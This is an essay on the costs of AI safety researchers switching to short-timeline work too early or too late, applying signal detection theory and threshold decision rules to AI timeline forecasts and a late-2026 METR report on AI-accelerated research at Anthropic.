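# Switching AI safety work too early or too late: the costs of each error

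## AI timelines, pivots and the two ways to mistime one

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophes. Some people in the field do technical research on AI systems, and others work on AI governance, which covers laws, company rules and international agreements. Almost every plan in the field depends on a guess about when AI will become powerful enough to change the world. Someone who expects this in two years will not start a doctorate, while someone who expects it in twenty may reasonably found a research institute. When the guess changes, people have to decide whether to change their work too, and they can switch too early or too late.

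Transformative AI is AI capable enough to change civilisation. *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 Forethought essay by Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, gives three examples: AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (if its goals differed from the ones its makers intended), AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the worldwide rate of technological progress. Ord sets the bar this high because most efforts to make the arrival of AI go well need to produce results before that point, and those that mature afterwards will probably face disruption. Speaking to Wiblin (2026) in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he called this point "the deadline for alignment".

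A person's AI timelines are their probability distribution over when transformative AI will arrive. In conversation, people often reduce the distribution to a single year ("my timelines are 2030"), and Ord thinks this habit is harmful.

### A distribution instead of a date

Ord's own median date for transformative AI is 2038. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, which leaves about a 10% chance that it arrives before 2029 and another 10% that it arrives after about 2126. He also puts roughly a 20% chance on the five years after he wrote. His distribution peaks early and has a very long tail, so the median year is not an especially likely one. In July 2026 he repeated the 2038 figure to Wiblin and added that he could not rule out arrival in nine months.

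Ord argues that everyone should hold timelines of roughly this shape, which he calls broad. Well-informed people have disagreed about the date for years, and giving a narrow range means betting that those who disagree with you see less clearly than you do. People thought to be firmly on one side are also unsure themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, is known for very short timelines. Yet Ord reproduces a distribution of Kokotajlo's, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, that peaked in 2028 with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Its median was 2030 and its 80% interval stretched past 2050.

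Naming a single year also causes practical problems. Most listeners take "2030" to mean "between 2029 and 2031", and when the year passes uneventfully they stop trusting whoever named it. Ord splits Kokotajlo's distribution by US presidential term and gets 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. A planner who prepared only for the most likely term would ignore almost two-thirds of the probability.

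The case for a broad distribution seems sound, with two limits. Part of the disagreement between experts comes from their forecasting different things. Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch AI, Ord's example of long timelines, gives a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work, which is neither Kokotajlo's milestone nor Ord's. A broad distribution also does not determine where effort does the most good. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, agrees with Ord about breadth but tentatively suggests planning for timelines around the 30th percentile. On Ord's numbers, that falls somewhere between 2031 and 2038, well before the median.

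"Short" timelines are a few years or less, and "long" ones are a decade or more. Older writing uses the words differently. Ord credits the policy researcher Helen Toner with observing that before ChatGPT, "short" meant something like 10 to 20 years, which many people would now call long.

### Which work suits which timeline

Timelines matter to a project partly because they determine how long it has to pay off. Ord lists work that pays off only after a number of years: founding a research field or an organisation, doing foundational research, completing a PhD, rising through the ranks of government, training promising students and building a movement. Much of this is serial work, meaning its steps must follow one another, so more people or money cannot shorten it much.

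Short timelines favour work that can take effect immediately. Delaney's example is policy and governance work inside the companies that develop AI. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives another example, detailed plans for reducing risk with safety techniques that are ready to use.

The other thing that changes is the world in which the work lands. The Forethought note compares three dates for the full automation of AI research, a milestone that would probably come somewhat before transformative AI in Ord's sense:

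- By the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies very probably gets there first, in a world with no binding international agreements on the subject.
- By 2035 there is a substantial chance that China leads, and other firms or a government project may have overtaken today's leaders.
- By 2045 China and the United States are about equally likely to be in front.

Building up AI safety research in China is more valuable on long timelines, because the work takes years and because Chinese attitudes are more likely to matter if transformative AI arrives later. Supporting candidates for junior political offices is also more valuable, because they need time to reach senior ones. Ord told Wiblin that a European alternative to the American AI companies would be pointless if transformative AI were two years away, but might be the most important project of all if it were ten years away.

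Some work is useful on almost any timeline. Delaney puts US government policy in this group, and the Forethought note points out that research aimed at short timelines also builds a community of researchers who could later turn to other problems. But the note also argues that not all long-timeline work can be put off, because some of it needs an early start.

In the note, "leverage" means the expected effect of a unit of effort, given that a particular timeline is the true one. A researcher may think long timelines are more likely and still focus on short ones, if she expects to achieve much more in the worlds where little time remains.

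### Pivots and the four cases

A pivot is a deliberate move of people, money or public effort from work suited to long timelines to work suited to short ones. Jurkovic (2026) called for one on 13 November in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*. He argues that most nontechnical people in AI safety are pursuing plans unlikely to pay off within 6 to 12 months. He says they should probably press AI companies to slow down or pause instead, lobby California's government for a law or executive order to the same effect, or, if a major incident occurs, lobby Washington.

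Whether the move turns out well depends on a fact that nobody yet has. With two choices and two kinds of world there are four cases, each with an invented example:

| | Timelines turn out short | Timelines turn out long |
|---|---|---|
| **Switch now** | **Well-timed pivot.** A policy researcher shelves a book and lobbies for a state law on AI development. The law takes effect a year before transformative AI arrives in 2029. | **Premature pivot.** A doctoral student drops foundational research to patch the safeguards of current models. Transformative AI arrives in 2042, from different methods, and the foundational work is still missing. |
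| **Stay for now** | **Late pivot, or none.** A charity runs summer schools for teenagers until late 2028, then rushes its staff into company safety work a few months before transformative AI arrives. | **Staying put, correctly.** An academic spends ten years building a new research field, and its graduates are advising governments well before transformative AI arrives. |

The last case resembles a real one. Ord hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he feared that advanced AI was too close. There was time after all, and he now counts the book among the best things he has done.

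Pivoting too early is a false alarm that wastes long projects, training and credibility. A pivot that comes too late is a full or partial miss, which can lose the chance to pass a law or reach an agreement and forces unfinished safety techniques into use.

The cost of an error is how much worse the outcome is than it would have been under the best action for that world. The lobbyist's cost of error in the first case is therefore zero, even if the law fails and disaster follows, provided that nothing else would have worked better. Whether a pivot was premature depends on how the world turned out, so a premature pivot can still have been a reasonable decision.

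The table oversimplifies the problem, because Ord's figures put roughly 30% of the probability between 2031 and 2038, where neither label fits well. An arrival in 2033 would leave enough time for a five-year project begun in 2026 but not for a ten-year one, so staying would have been right for someone on the shorter project and perhaps wrong for someone on the longer one. Communities also rarely switch all at once, but instead shift a share of their people and money, and they can get the share wrong.

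In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says plans should survive both errors. He thinks a plan is bad if it assumes more time than 2027 allows, or if it stakes everything on 2027 and has no fallback if the year passes without superintelligence. Meeting both conditions is hard within one person's career. Ord's answer is to divide the labour, so that individuals specialise while the field as a whole covers each plausible period.

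### Changes of course that are easy to confuse with these errors

People in AI safety change direction for many reasons, and only some concern timelines. Leicht, who writes on AI policy, urged the safety movement to pivot fast because the debate had become polarised and policymakers no longer saw the movement's members as neutral experts. His argument would be the same whether transformative AI were five or fifteen years away. Others change direction after losing faith in a research programme. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field, had partly lost faith in one before it changed its strategy.

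One test of whether a move was premature is whether the person would have made it even if convinced that transformative AI was twenty years away. If so, long timelines do not make the move premature. It may still have been a mistake, for instance because the abandoned research was better than it looked, but not one of timing. Motives are usually mixed, in which case only part of the loss is due to the person's beliefs about timelines.

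Never switching also differs from switching late. Elmore (2025) argues in *Enough about AI timelines* that most revisions of timelines are irrelevant to anyone with a strong enough intervention. She campaigns for an indefinite pause in the development of the most advanced models and would do so on almost any forecast, so people in her position have no pivot to mistime. But this argument holds only if the campaign really is worth running on almost any forecast, and a campaign that tells the public that danger is imminent may be harder to sustain in its tenth year than in its first.

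If timelines turn out to be short, someone whose work depends on long timelines and who never pivots loses everything the alternative work could have achieved. Pivoting late saves some of it. Whether a pivot comes too late depends on how long the new work takes as much as on when advanced AI arrives. Two years before arrival, there is still time for a lobbying campaign of 6 to 12 months, but not for a treaty that takes five years to negotiate.

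People can also mistime the reverse pivot, from short-timeline work back to long-timeline work, in both directions. A campaigner goes back too soon if she takes a quiet 2027 as proof that the alarm was false, enrols for a PhD, and is in her second year when transformative AI arrives. Another stays in emergency mode until 2035, so the research field he might have founded starts eight years late. Delaney thinks moving from short-timeline work to long is generally the easier pivot, because long timelines leave time to make a new plan, but he makes an exception for work such as community building, which nobody can rush at the end. That exception covers much of the work that would be needed if timelines are long. Forecasts also give no steady guidance on when to go back. Kokotajlo's had lengthened somewhat before *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote,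 brought the forecast for the automation of AI research forward to 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

The question of when to switch is pressing in late 2026 because of a report by METR, a research nonprofit. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) found that progress at the AI company Anthropic was running at very roughly twice its earlier pace, mostly because of AI itself. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its rival OpenAI found only a small speed-up in its own models on a similar measure, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Within days of METR's report there were calls to abandon long projects, but most of the people they were addressed to cannot check the findings behind them.

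## How the costs of each error set the threshold for switching

The director of a small AI safety team is a few years into a ten-year research programme that is worth finishing only if timelines are long. She puts a 20% chance on short timelines, roughly the figure Ord gives for the five years after his essay, and 80% on long ones. She doesn't have to think short timelines are likely before she switches, because switching too late may be far worse than switching too early. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of yes-or-no decisions made on uncertain evidence, helps to show how probable short timelines must be to justify switching.

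### Better evidence and lower standards

Engineers developed signal detection theory in the 1950s for electronic signals, and the psychologists David Green and John Swets set it out in a standard 1966 book. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* introduces it with the example of someone looking down a street on a foggy night, trying to tell whether anybody is there. She hears what may be footsteps and sees what may be an outline. The theory assumes that the evidence adds up to a single number, which is higher on average when somebody is there. But the number is sometimes high on an empty street and low when a person is approaching, so she will make mistakes whatever rule she follows.

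Saying "yes" when somebody is there is a hit, and saying "no" is a miss. When nobody is there, "yes" is a false alarm and "no" is a correct rejection. For the director, the signal is short timelines and "yes" means switching, so a false alarm is switching too early and a miss is switching too late or never.

How often each of these happens depends on two numbers, sensitivity and the criterion. Sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), is the difference between the average evidence with a signal and the average without one, divided by the standard deviation of the evidence. When d′ is zero, the evidence doesn't help the observer tell whether there is a signal. The criterion is the amount of evidence the observer requires before saying "yes". Lowering the criterion produces more hits and more false alarms but doesn't change d′.

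*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with breast cancer screening. A radiologist who orders further tests whenever the probability of cancer exceeds 5% might catch 80 of every 100 cancers and alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women. If she lowers the threshold to 2%, she might catch 95 cancers but alarm 50 healthy women. Her ability to tell women with cancer from healthy women, measured by d′, is almost the same at both thresholds.

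Better evidence can reduce one type of error without increasing the other. In an experiment that Swets and colleagues describe, six general radiologists read a set of mammograms in their usual way. Months later they read them again with a checklist of features and a statistical estimate of the probability of cancer. With false alarms held at 20%, their hit rate rose from 67% to 80%. Or they could have kept the old hit rate and cut false alarms to 8%.

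In AI safety, it is easy to confuse judging timelines better with being more willing to switch. If Anthropic released the evidence it redacted from METR's report, people might become better at telling short timelines from long ones. More nervousness alone would lead the field to switch in time more often if timelines are short, but also to switch too early more often if they are long.

### Deriving the threshold

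Let p be the director's probability of short timelines after she has looked at the evidence. C_early is the cost of pivoting too early, and C_late is the cost of pivoting too late or never. A correct choice has zero cost.

If she switches, she is wrong only if timelines are long, so her expected cost is (1 − p) × C_early. If she stays, she is wrong only if they are short, and her expected cost is p × C_late. Switching is better when p × C_late is greater than (1 − p) × C_early. Solving for p gives the switching threshold:

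**Switch when P(short | evidence) > C_early / (C_early + C_late)**

Doctors have had this rule since 1975, when Pauker and Kassirer published it as a guide to treatment when the diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write it as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. With C_late in place of B and C_early in place of H, the formula is the same as the one for switching. Doctors also weigh these benefits and harms by intuition. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, they may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill and needs quick action, but they want to be nearly certain of lung cancer before starting chemotherapy.

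The rule has an equivalent form that separates new evidence from what the director believed before. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if timelines are short, divided by the probability of seeing it if they are long. By Bayes' rule, her new odds on short timelines are her old odds multiplied by this ratio. So the threshold becomes:

**Switch when the likelihood ratio > [P(long) / P(short)] × [C_early / C_late]**

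The probabilities on the right are the ones she held before seeing the evidence. The two brackets can favor opposite criteria, as in Landy's example of airport baggage screeners. Bombs are very rare, which favors a strict criterion, but missing one is disastrous, which favors a lenient one. He adds that people seem to be poor at choosing the best criterion when the odds are far from even.

### The director's numbers

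Suppose the director thinks switching too late would do nine times as much harm as switching too early. Her threshold for switching is then 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Since she already puts 20% on short timelines, she should switch before seeing any new evidence. The required likelihood ratio is (80/20) × (1/9), or 0.44, so only evidence at least 2.25 times as probable under long timelines as under short ones would justify staying.

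If she thinks a late error is only three times as costly as an early one, the threshold is 25% and the required ratio is 1.33. She should stay, but modest evidence would change that. If she judges a finding like METR's about Anthropic to be 1.5 times as probable under short timelines, her probability of short timelines rises from 20% to 27% and she should switch. If she judges it only 1.2 times as probable, her probability rises to 23% and she should stay. Outsiders could reasonably choose either figure because so much of the evidence is redacted.

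How often each threshold leads her to the wrong choice depends on d′. The table follows Landy's standard model, in which the evidence is normally distributed with the same spread in both kinds of world. The best criterion is then d′/2 + ln(β)/d′, where β is the required likelihood ratio and the average evidence when timelines are long is set to zero.

| | Late error 9 times as costly | Late error 3 times as costly |
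|---|---|---|
| Threshold probability | 10% | 25% |
| Required likelihood ratio | 0.44 | 1.33 |
| Switch on the 20% prior alone? | Yes | No |
| Criterion when d′ = 1 | −0.31 | 0.79 |
| Short-timeline worlds caught when d′ = 1 | 90% | 58% |
| False alarms in long-timeline worlds when d′ = 1 | 62% | 22% |
| Short-timeline worlds caught when d′ = 2 | 92% | 80% |
| False alarms in long-timeline worlds when d′ = 2 | 28% | 13% |

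At a cost ratio of nine, the 10% threshold has the lowest total cost for evidence of this quality, even though its false-alarm rate is 62%. Suppose that 20 of 100 possible worlds have short timelines, and that each premature pivot costs one unit and each missed short-timeline world costs nine. With the 10% threshold and a d′ of 1, the director makes about 50 premature pivots and misses about 2 short-timeline worlds, for a total cost of 67 units. With a 25% threshold, she would miss 8 short-timeline worlds and the total would rise to 92. Always switching costs 80, and never switching costs 180. If she kept the 10% threshold and could double d′ to 2, the cost would drop from 67 to about 36, so better evidence is worth at least as much to her as a better threshold.

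These error rates are illustrative, because measuring d′ takes many cases with known outcomes and transformative AI will arrive only once. But the threshold does not depend on d′, so the director can use it without knowing d′, provided her probability already takes the evidence into account.

The director also has more than two options. Swets and colleagues point out that a decision-maker with a graded set of actions can set several thresholds. She might retrain two of her staff at 10%, move half the team at 25% and close the old programme only at 50%. The simple rule also assumes a single decision, but she may be able to wait for more evidence before deciding.

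### Ninety-nine false alarms

Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, uses similar arithmetic to defend frequent warnings. If losing a flock to a wolf is a hundred times worse than responding to a false alarm, then stopping one real attack is worth responding to as many as 99 false alarms. This fits the formula, which gives a threshold of 1/101, slightly under 1%, at a cost ratio of 100. One wolf in 100 alarms is a 1% chance, just above that threshold.

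Grace concludes that people who warn of unlikely disasters should expect most of those disasters not to happen, even when their probabilities are right. She objects to the custom of treating a single unfulfilled warning as a disgrace, which makes people hold back until they are certain. She would prefer detailed track records with good scoring. This seems right about unfulfilled warnings, which prove very little when the warner gave a probability of 1%.

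But the figure of 99 depends on the hundredth alarm working as well as the first. If each false alarm cuts the chance of a response to the next one by 5%, the chance of a response to a real wolf after 99 false alarms is 0.6%. The number of false alarms justified by one real wolf then falls from 99 to 26. With a cut of 1% per false alarm, the number is 56, and with 10% it is 16. These rates are invented, but even the mildest removes nearly half of the false alarms allowed by Grace's arithmetic.

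The listeners' losses may also differ from those of the person warning them. One reader replied to Grace that the shepherd might lose a hundred times as much from a wolf as from a false alarm, while his neighbours lose only ten times as much. The neighbours would then be right to stop coming long before the shepherd should stop calling. A policymaker who hears warnings from AI safety researchers may be in the neighbours' position.

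The formula can account for all of this, because lost credibility is part of C_early. If counting it doubled the director's cost of a premature pivot, her cost ratio would fall from 9 to 4.5 and her threshold would rise from 10% to 18%. She would still switch, but only just. If the ratio had started at 3, the same doubling would raise the threshold from 25% to 40%.

Grace's argument is about warnings, and it also transfers badly to pivots because they take much more time. A warning may take an afternoon to write, but a research team can lose years by switching. No researcher has time for even five premature pivots in a career, let alone 99. A threshold that is right for issuing a warning may therefore be too low for closing a programme.

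### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

The rule needs a probability, and some critics think that the probabilities people offer about AI are little more than guesses. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, make the case at length. The two computer scientists reposted the essay in October 2026, convinced that the estimates had become no more rigorous. They see only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic:

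- **Past cases.** Insurers can predict car accidents from records of similar drivers, but extinction caused by AI resembles nothing in the record.
- **A trusted theory.** Astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones. No comparable model exists for technological progress or for how governments will respond to it.
- **A forecaster's track record.** Skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI, and ordinary scoring barely detects people who exaggerate small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is perfect except that she never gives a probability below 1%. Telling her apart from a flawless rival would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule.

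In a forecasting tournament held in late 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while the median forecasting specialist gave 0.38%. Months of argument did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer, even though participants could earn money by changing other people's minds.

The director needs the probability that transformative AI arrives soon, not the probability that it kills everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor think that forecasting AI milestones is more achievable, because forecasters can build a track record on them. But in the same essay they complain that milestones are either too vague to score or too narrow to matter, and transformative AI is fairly vague. Her 20% is better supported than an extinction estimate, but it is still partly a guess.

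Even if she refuses to estimate the probability of short timelines, staying with the old programme means acting as though that probability were below her threshold. A reader commenting on the essay made the related point that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restricting AI development is a mistake either.

She also doesn't need a precise figure, only to know which side of the threshold she is on. Suppose she can say only that the probability of short timelines is between 15% and 35%. If the threshold is 10%, she should switch, and a more exact estimate wouldn't change that. If the threshold is 25%, her range includes both answers, so the objection has force.

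Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about public policy, and they accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they can examine, but a researcher choosing her next project does not. Their objection therefore counts much more against a law based on someone's probability estimate than against the director's pivot. For governments, they recommend measures that work across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The equivalent for timelines is work that is useful whether timelines are short or long, such as Delaney's example of US government policy.

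### Guessing at the costs

C_early and C_late are also guesses, and probably worse ones. Medical researchers can sometimes estimate such costs in dollars. *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* (Kaivanto and Steel, 2019) cites an analysis of screening for lead poisoning in which a false alarm cost $105 more than correctly clearing a healthy patient, and a miss cost $1,798 more than detecting the poisoning. Nobody has comparable figures for switching too early in AI safety.

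The rule needs only the ratio of the costs, though, and people can often state that ratio even when they can't estimate either cost. They can also infer it from a threshold. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. By the same reasoning, an AI safety researcher who puts 20% on short timelines and doesn't switch is acting as though switching too late were at most four times as bad as switching too early. Kaivanto and Steel caution that costs inferred this way would justify the threshold but need not be anyone's actual reason for choosing it.

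The remaining doubt calls for a sensitivity analysis, which varies the uncertain inputs to see whether the decision changes. At any probability p, switching and staying break even when a late error is (1 − p)/p times as costly as an early one. Across the director's range of 15% to 35%, this ratio falls from about 5.7 to about 1.9. If she is confident that a late error is more than 5.7 times as costly, she should switch at any probability in her range. If she is confident that it is less than 1.9 times as costly, she should stay. Between those figures the answer depends on guesses, and she would do better to look for a partial move that is easy to reverse than to argue over the exact numbers.

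### When the cost of being late is enormous

If AI might end civilisation, C_late looks almost unlimited. If it is a million times C_early, the threshold is about one in a million, and the rule seems to imply that everyone should abandon everything else on the faintest suspicion. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of God's existence makes belief rational because the stakes are infinite. They worry that it would lead governments to take drastic steps, such as stopping AI development, based on numbers with no method behind them.

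Part of the problem comes from measuring C_late wrongly. C_late is the difference between two outcomes, so it excludes losses that would have happened anyway. In the lead-poisoning figures, a missed case cost $6,159 and a detected one cost $4,361, so only the $1,798 difference belongs in the formula. Kaivanto and Steel note that failing to diagnose even a terrible disease may do little harm if it has no effective treatment. For the director, C_late is the part of the catastrophe her team would have averted by switching in time, minus any loss that a late switch could still recover.

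C_early should be calculated the same way, because her long programme also aims to prevent a catastrophe, though a later one. Suppose that switching would lower the chance of catastrophe by three in a million if timelines are short, and that staying would lower it by one in a million if they are long. The cost ratio is then three and the threshold is 25%, whether the catastrophe would kill a million people or everyone, because its size appears in both costs and cancels out. The threshold depends only on how much each kind of work would lower the risk under the timelines it suits.

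Fear of catastrophe can also be counted twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the threshold formula fails when the outcome a treatment is meant to prevent is also part of the disease's definition, because the same harm then affects both the probability and the cost. The director would make a similar mistake if she raised her 20% estimate to 30% "to be safe" and then applied a 10% threshold that already accounted for the harm of switching too late.

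A low starting probability can also keep the threshold high, even when a miss is much more costly than a false alarm. Kaivanto and Steel take a published estimate for tuberculosis in which a missed case is 400 times as costly as a false alarm, and apply it to a hypothetical test with a d′ of 1. At the American prevalence they use, 0.05%, the best criterion is so strict that it flags under 2% of healthy people and catches only 14% of the sick. With the same costs but the 0.87% prevalence found in Lusaka province in Zambia, it flags 78% of the healthy and catches 96% of the sick. The director starts with a probability of 20%, so at a cost ratio of 400 she would need a likelihood ratio of only 0.01 to switch, and almost no evidence could stop her from switching.

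The ratio stays moderate in her case because both of her options aim to prevent the same kind of disaster. It can be extreme for a campaign to halt AI development by law, where a false alarm would mostly mean lost income, delayed medicines and restricted freedom. These losses are so small compared with extinction that the formula can justify a halt at almost any probability of extinction, provided the halt would work. Any limit has to come from outside the formula, for instance from Narayanan and Kapoor's requirement that governments be able to justify such measures to the people who bear the losses.

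## Acting on noisy evidence or waiting for more

The threshold formula treats the pivot as a single decision, made on the evidence available at the time. In practice the director gets new forecasts, benchmark scores and company reports every month, and each time she can switch or wait for more. Waiting makes a premature pivot less likely, but it uses up time she will badly need if timelines are short.

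### Quickest change detection

Mathematicians call this kind of problem quickest change detection, and the Soviet mathematician Albert Shiryaev solved a standard version of it in the early 1960s. Imagine a machine that works properly until some unknown moment, when it starts to turn out faulty parts. An inspector takes one noisy measurement per hour and can stop the machine whenever she likes. If she stops it before the fault begins, she has raised a false alarm. If she stops it afterwards, everything made in between is scrap. Shiryaev looked for the rule that minimises

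**P(false alarm) + c × expected delay**

where c is the cost of one unit of delay, on a scale where a false alarm costs 1. The inspector knows how likely the fault is to begin in any given hour and how the measurements behave before and after it. After each one she updates the probability that the fault has already begun. The best rule is to stop the machine as soon as that probability crosses a fixed threshold, which is lower when delay is expensive. How long she has already waited makes no difference.

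In AI, the change might be the moment when AI starts to speed up its own development. The arithmetic is easier if timelines are either short or long from the start. Suppose a policy researcher puts 10% on short timelines and gets one reading a month, each 1.5 times as likely under short timelines as under long ones. Her odds start at 1 to 9 and grow by half with every reading, so her probability of short timelines reaches 27% after three readings, 56% after six and 91% after eleven. If she also thought, as in Shiryaev's problem, that a long-timeline world had a 2% chance each month of turning into a short-timeline one, she would pass 25%, 50% and 90% after two, five and ten readings.

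Real readings rarely point the same way for eleven months in a row. An indicator that points the right way 60% of the time would give her a ratio of 1.5 to 1, and each monthly reading that points to long timelines cancels one that points to short timelines. To pass 25%, she needs three more readings that point to short timelines than to long ones, which takes much longer than three months.

| Switch when P(short) passes | Lead needed | Average wait if timelines are short | Chance of ever switching if they are long |
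|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 readings | 15 months | 30% |
| 50% | 6 readings | 30 months | 9% |
| 90% | 11 readings | 55 months | 1% |

If a false alarm is as bad as 20 months of delay, the 50% rule has the lowest expected loss at 0.23, compared with 0.34 for the 25% rule and 0.29 for the 90% rule. If a false alarm is only as bad as five months of delay, the 25% rule is best. The 90% rule is worse than these figures suggest, because short timelines mean a few years at most. Transformative AI would probably have arrived within 55 months, so demanding near-certainty from evidence this weak more or less means never switching.

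### Following the forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the small group behind *AI 2027*, has publicly revised its forecasts often enough to test what following them would have meant. Until August 2026 its main milestone was the "automated coder", AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In December 2025 the group's new model put this milestone about three years later than its previous model had, largely because the forecasters now expected less help from partly automated research. The group then moved its dates earlier in April 2026 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) and again in August (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

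| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

On 10 November Lifland and colleagues moved to a harder milestone, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. All of them now expect it in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. Less than three months earlier Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

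A researcher might do short-timeline work whenever the median forecast is less than three years away. If she followed Kokotajlo's forecasts and had already switched to short-timeline work when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, she would have gone back to long-timeline work in December 2025 and switched again in April 2026. Four months is too short to get anything out of a PhD or a new institute, so she would have moved twice and gained almost nothing. If she followed Lifland's forecasts, she would have stayed in long-timeline work until November 2026. That is seven months later than her last switch under Kokotajlo's, even though the two men work together and look at much the same data.

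She could have avoided switching back and forth by using two thresholds instead of one, pivoting when the median was less than three years away but going back only when it was more than five. Kokotajlo's December forecast was about four years away, so she would have stayed where she was. The more she would lose by switching, the wider the gap between the thresholds should be.

The medians also make the forecasts look steadier than they are. Lifland's 80% interval in August ran from June 2027 to October 2070, so a shift of a few months in the median is little reason to change jobs. The April shift came from judgement as well as data. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of what an automated coder requires because one model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him.

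Much of the rest came from METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Individual readings are very noisy. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model, with an upper limit of over 20 hours that METR attributed to a shortage of test data. At an 80% success rate, the horizon fell to 27 minutes. Opus 4.6 then scored 12 hours, double the figure for a rival released two months earlier. Understanding AI attributes much of the impression that progress was accelerating to that score. In March 2026, METR corrected its method and cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. If horizons double every four months, a 20% cut equals about six weeks of progress.

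Forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus moved the opposite way. The median date for the first general AI system went from around 2031 in early 2025 to October 2032 by late July 2026. Someone relying on those forecasts would have seen no reason to switch, at least until METR's report on Anthropic in November.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Lifland and colleagues say that report was the biggest reason for their November revision. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. Mowshowitz presents their conclusions at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI). METR's estimate of a rough doubling is for well-specified tasks, against a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the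 true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But that interval holds only for METR's way of analysing the benchmarks. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 times, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9 times, and that including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR has two explanations for that lower figure, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'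 are.

METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but is unsure of that figure too. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists reasons why the overall estimate could be wrong in either direction. It may be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may overstate progress on real work, and because the earlier period may have been unusually slow. It may prove too low if AI takes over more of the research.

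Anthropic's redactions stop outsiders from settling these questions. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argues that the details would show rivals how to go faster. He may well be right, but policymakers still have to rely on METR's judgement, and METR warns that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

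METR's figures surprised the forecasters. Before the report, even Kokotajlo's version of their model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026, which is what they now infer from those figures. When a noisy measurement contradicts a model this sharply, either could be wrong, and anyone who had trusted the model should probably settle on a speed-up somewhat below METR's central estimate. Mowshowitz objects that the result should have surprised nobody, since six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. If he is right, the forecasters revised their November estimate partly because of evidence they already had.

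Detection was slow even for people with inside access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but says those models may already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. The public learned of this assessment on 5 November, 16 weeks later.

### Readings that share a source

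Within a week of METR's report, the director could have read several more alarming pieces. Cotra wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz called the situation grim, and Lifland and colleagues revised their forecast. Counting METR's report, she might think she had four pieces of evidence.

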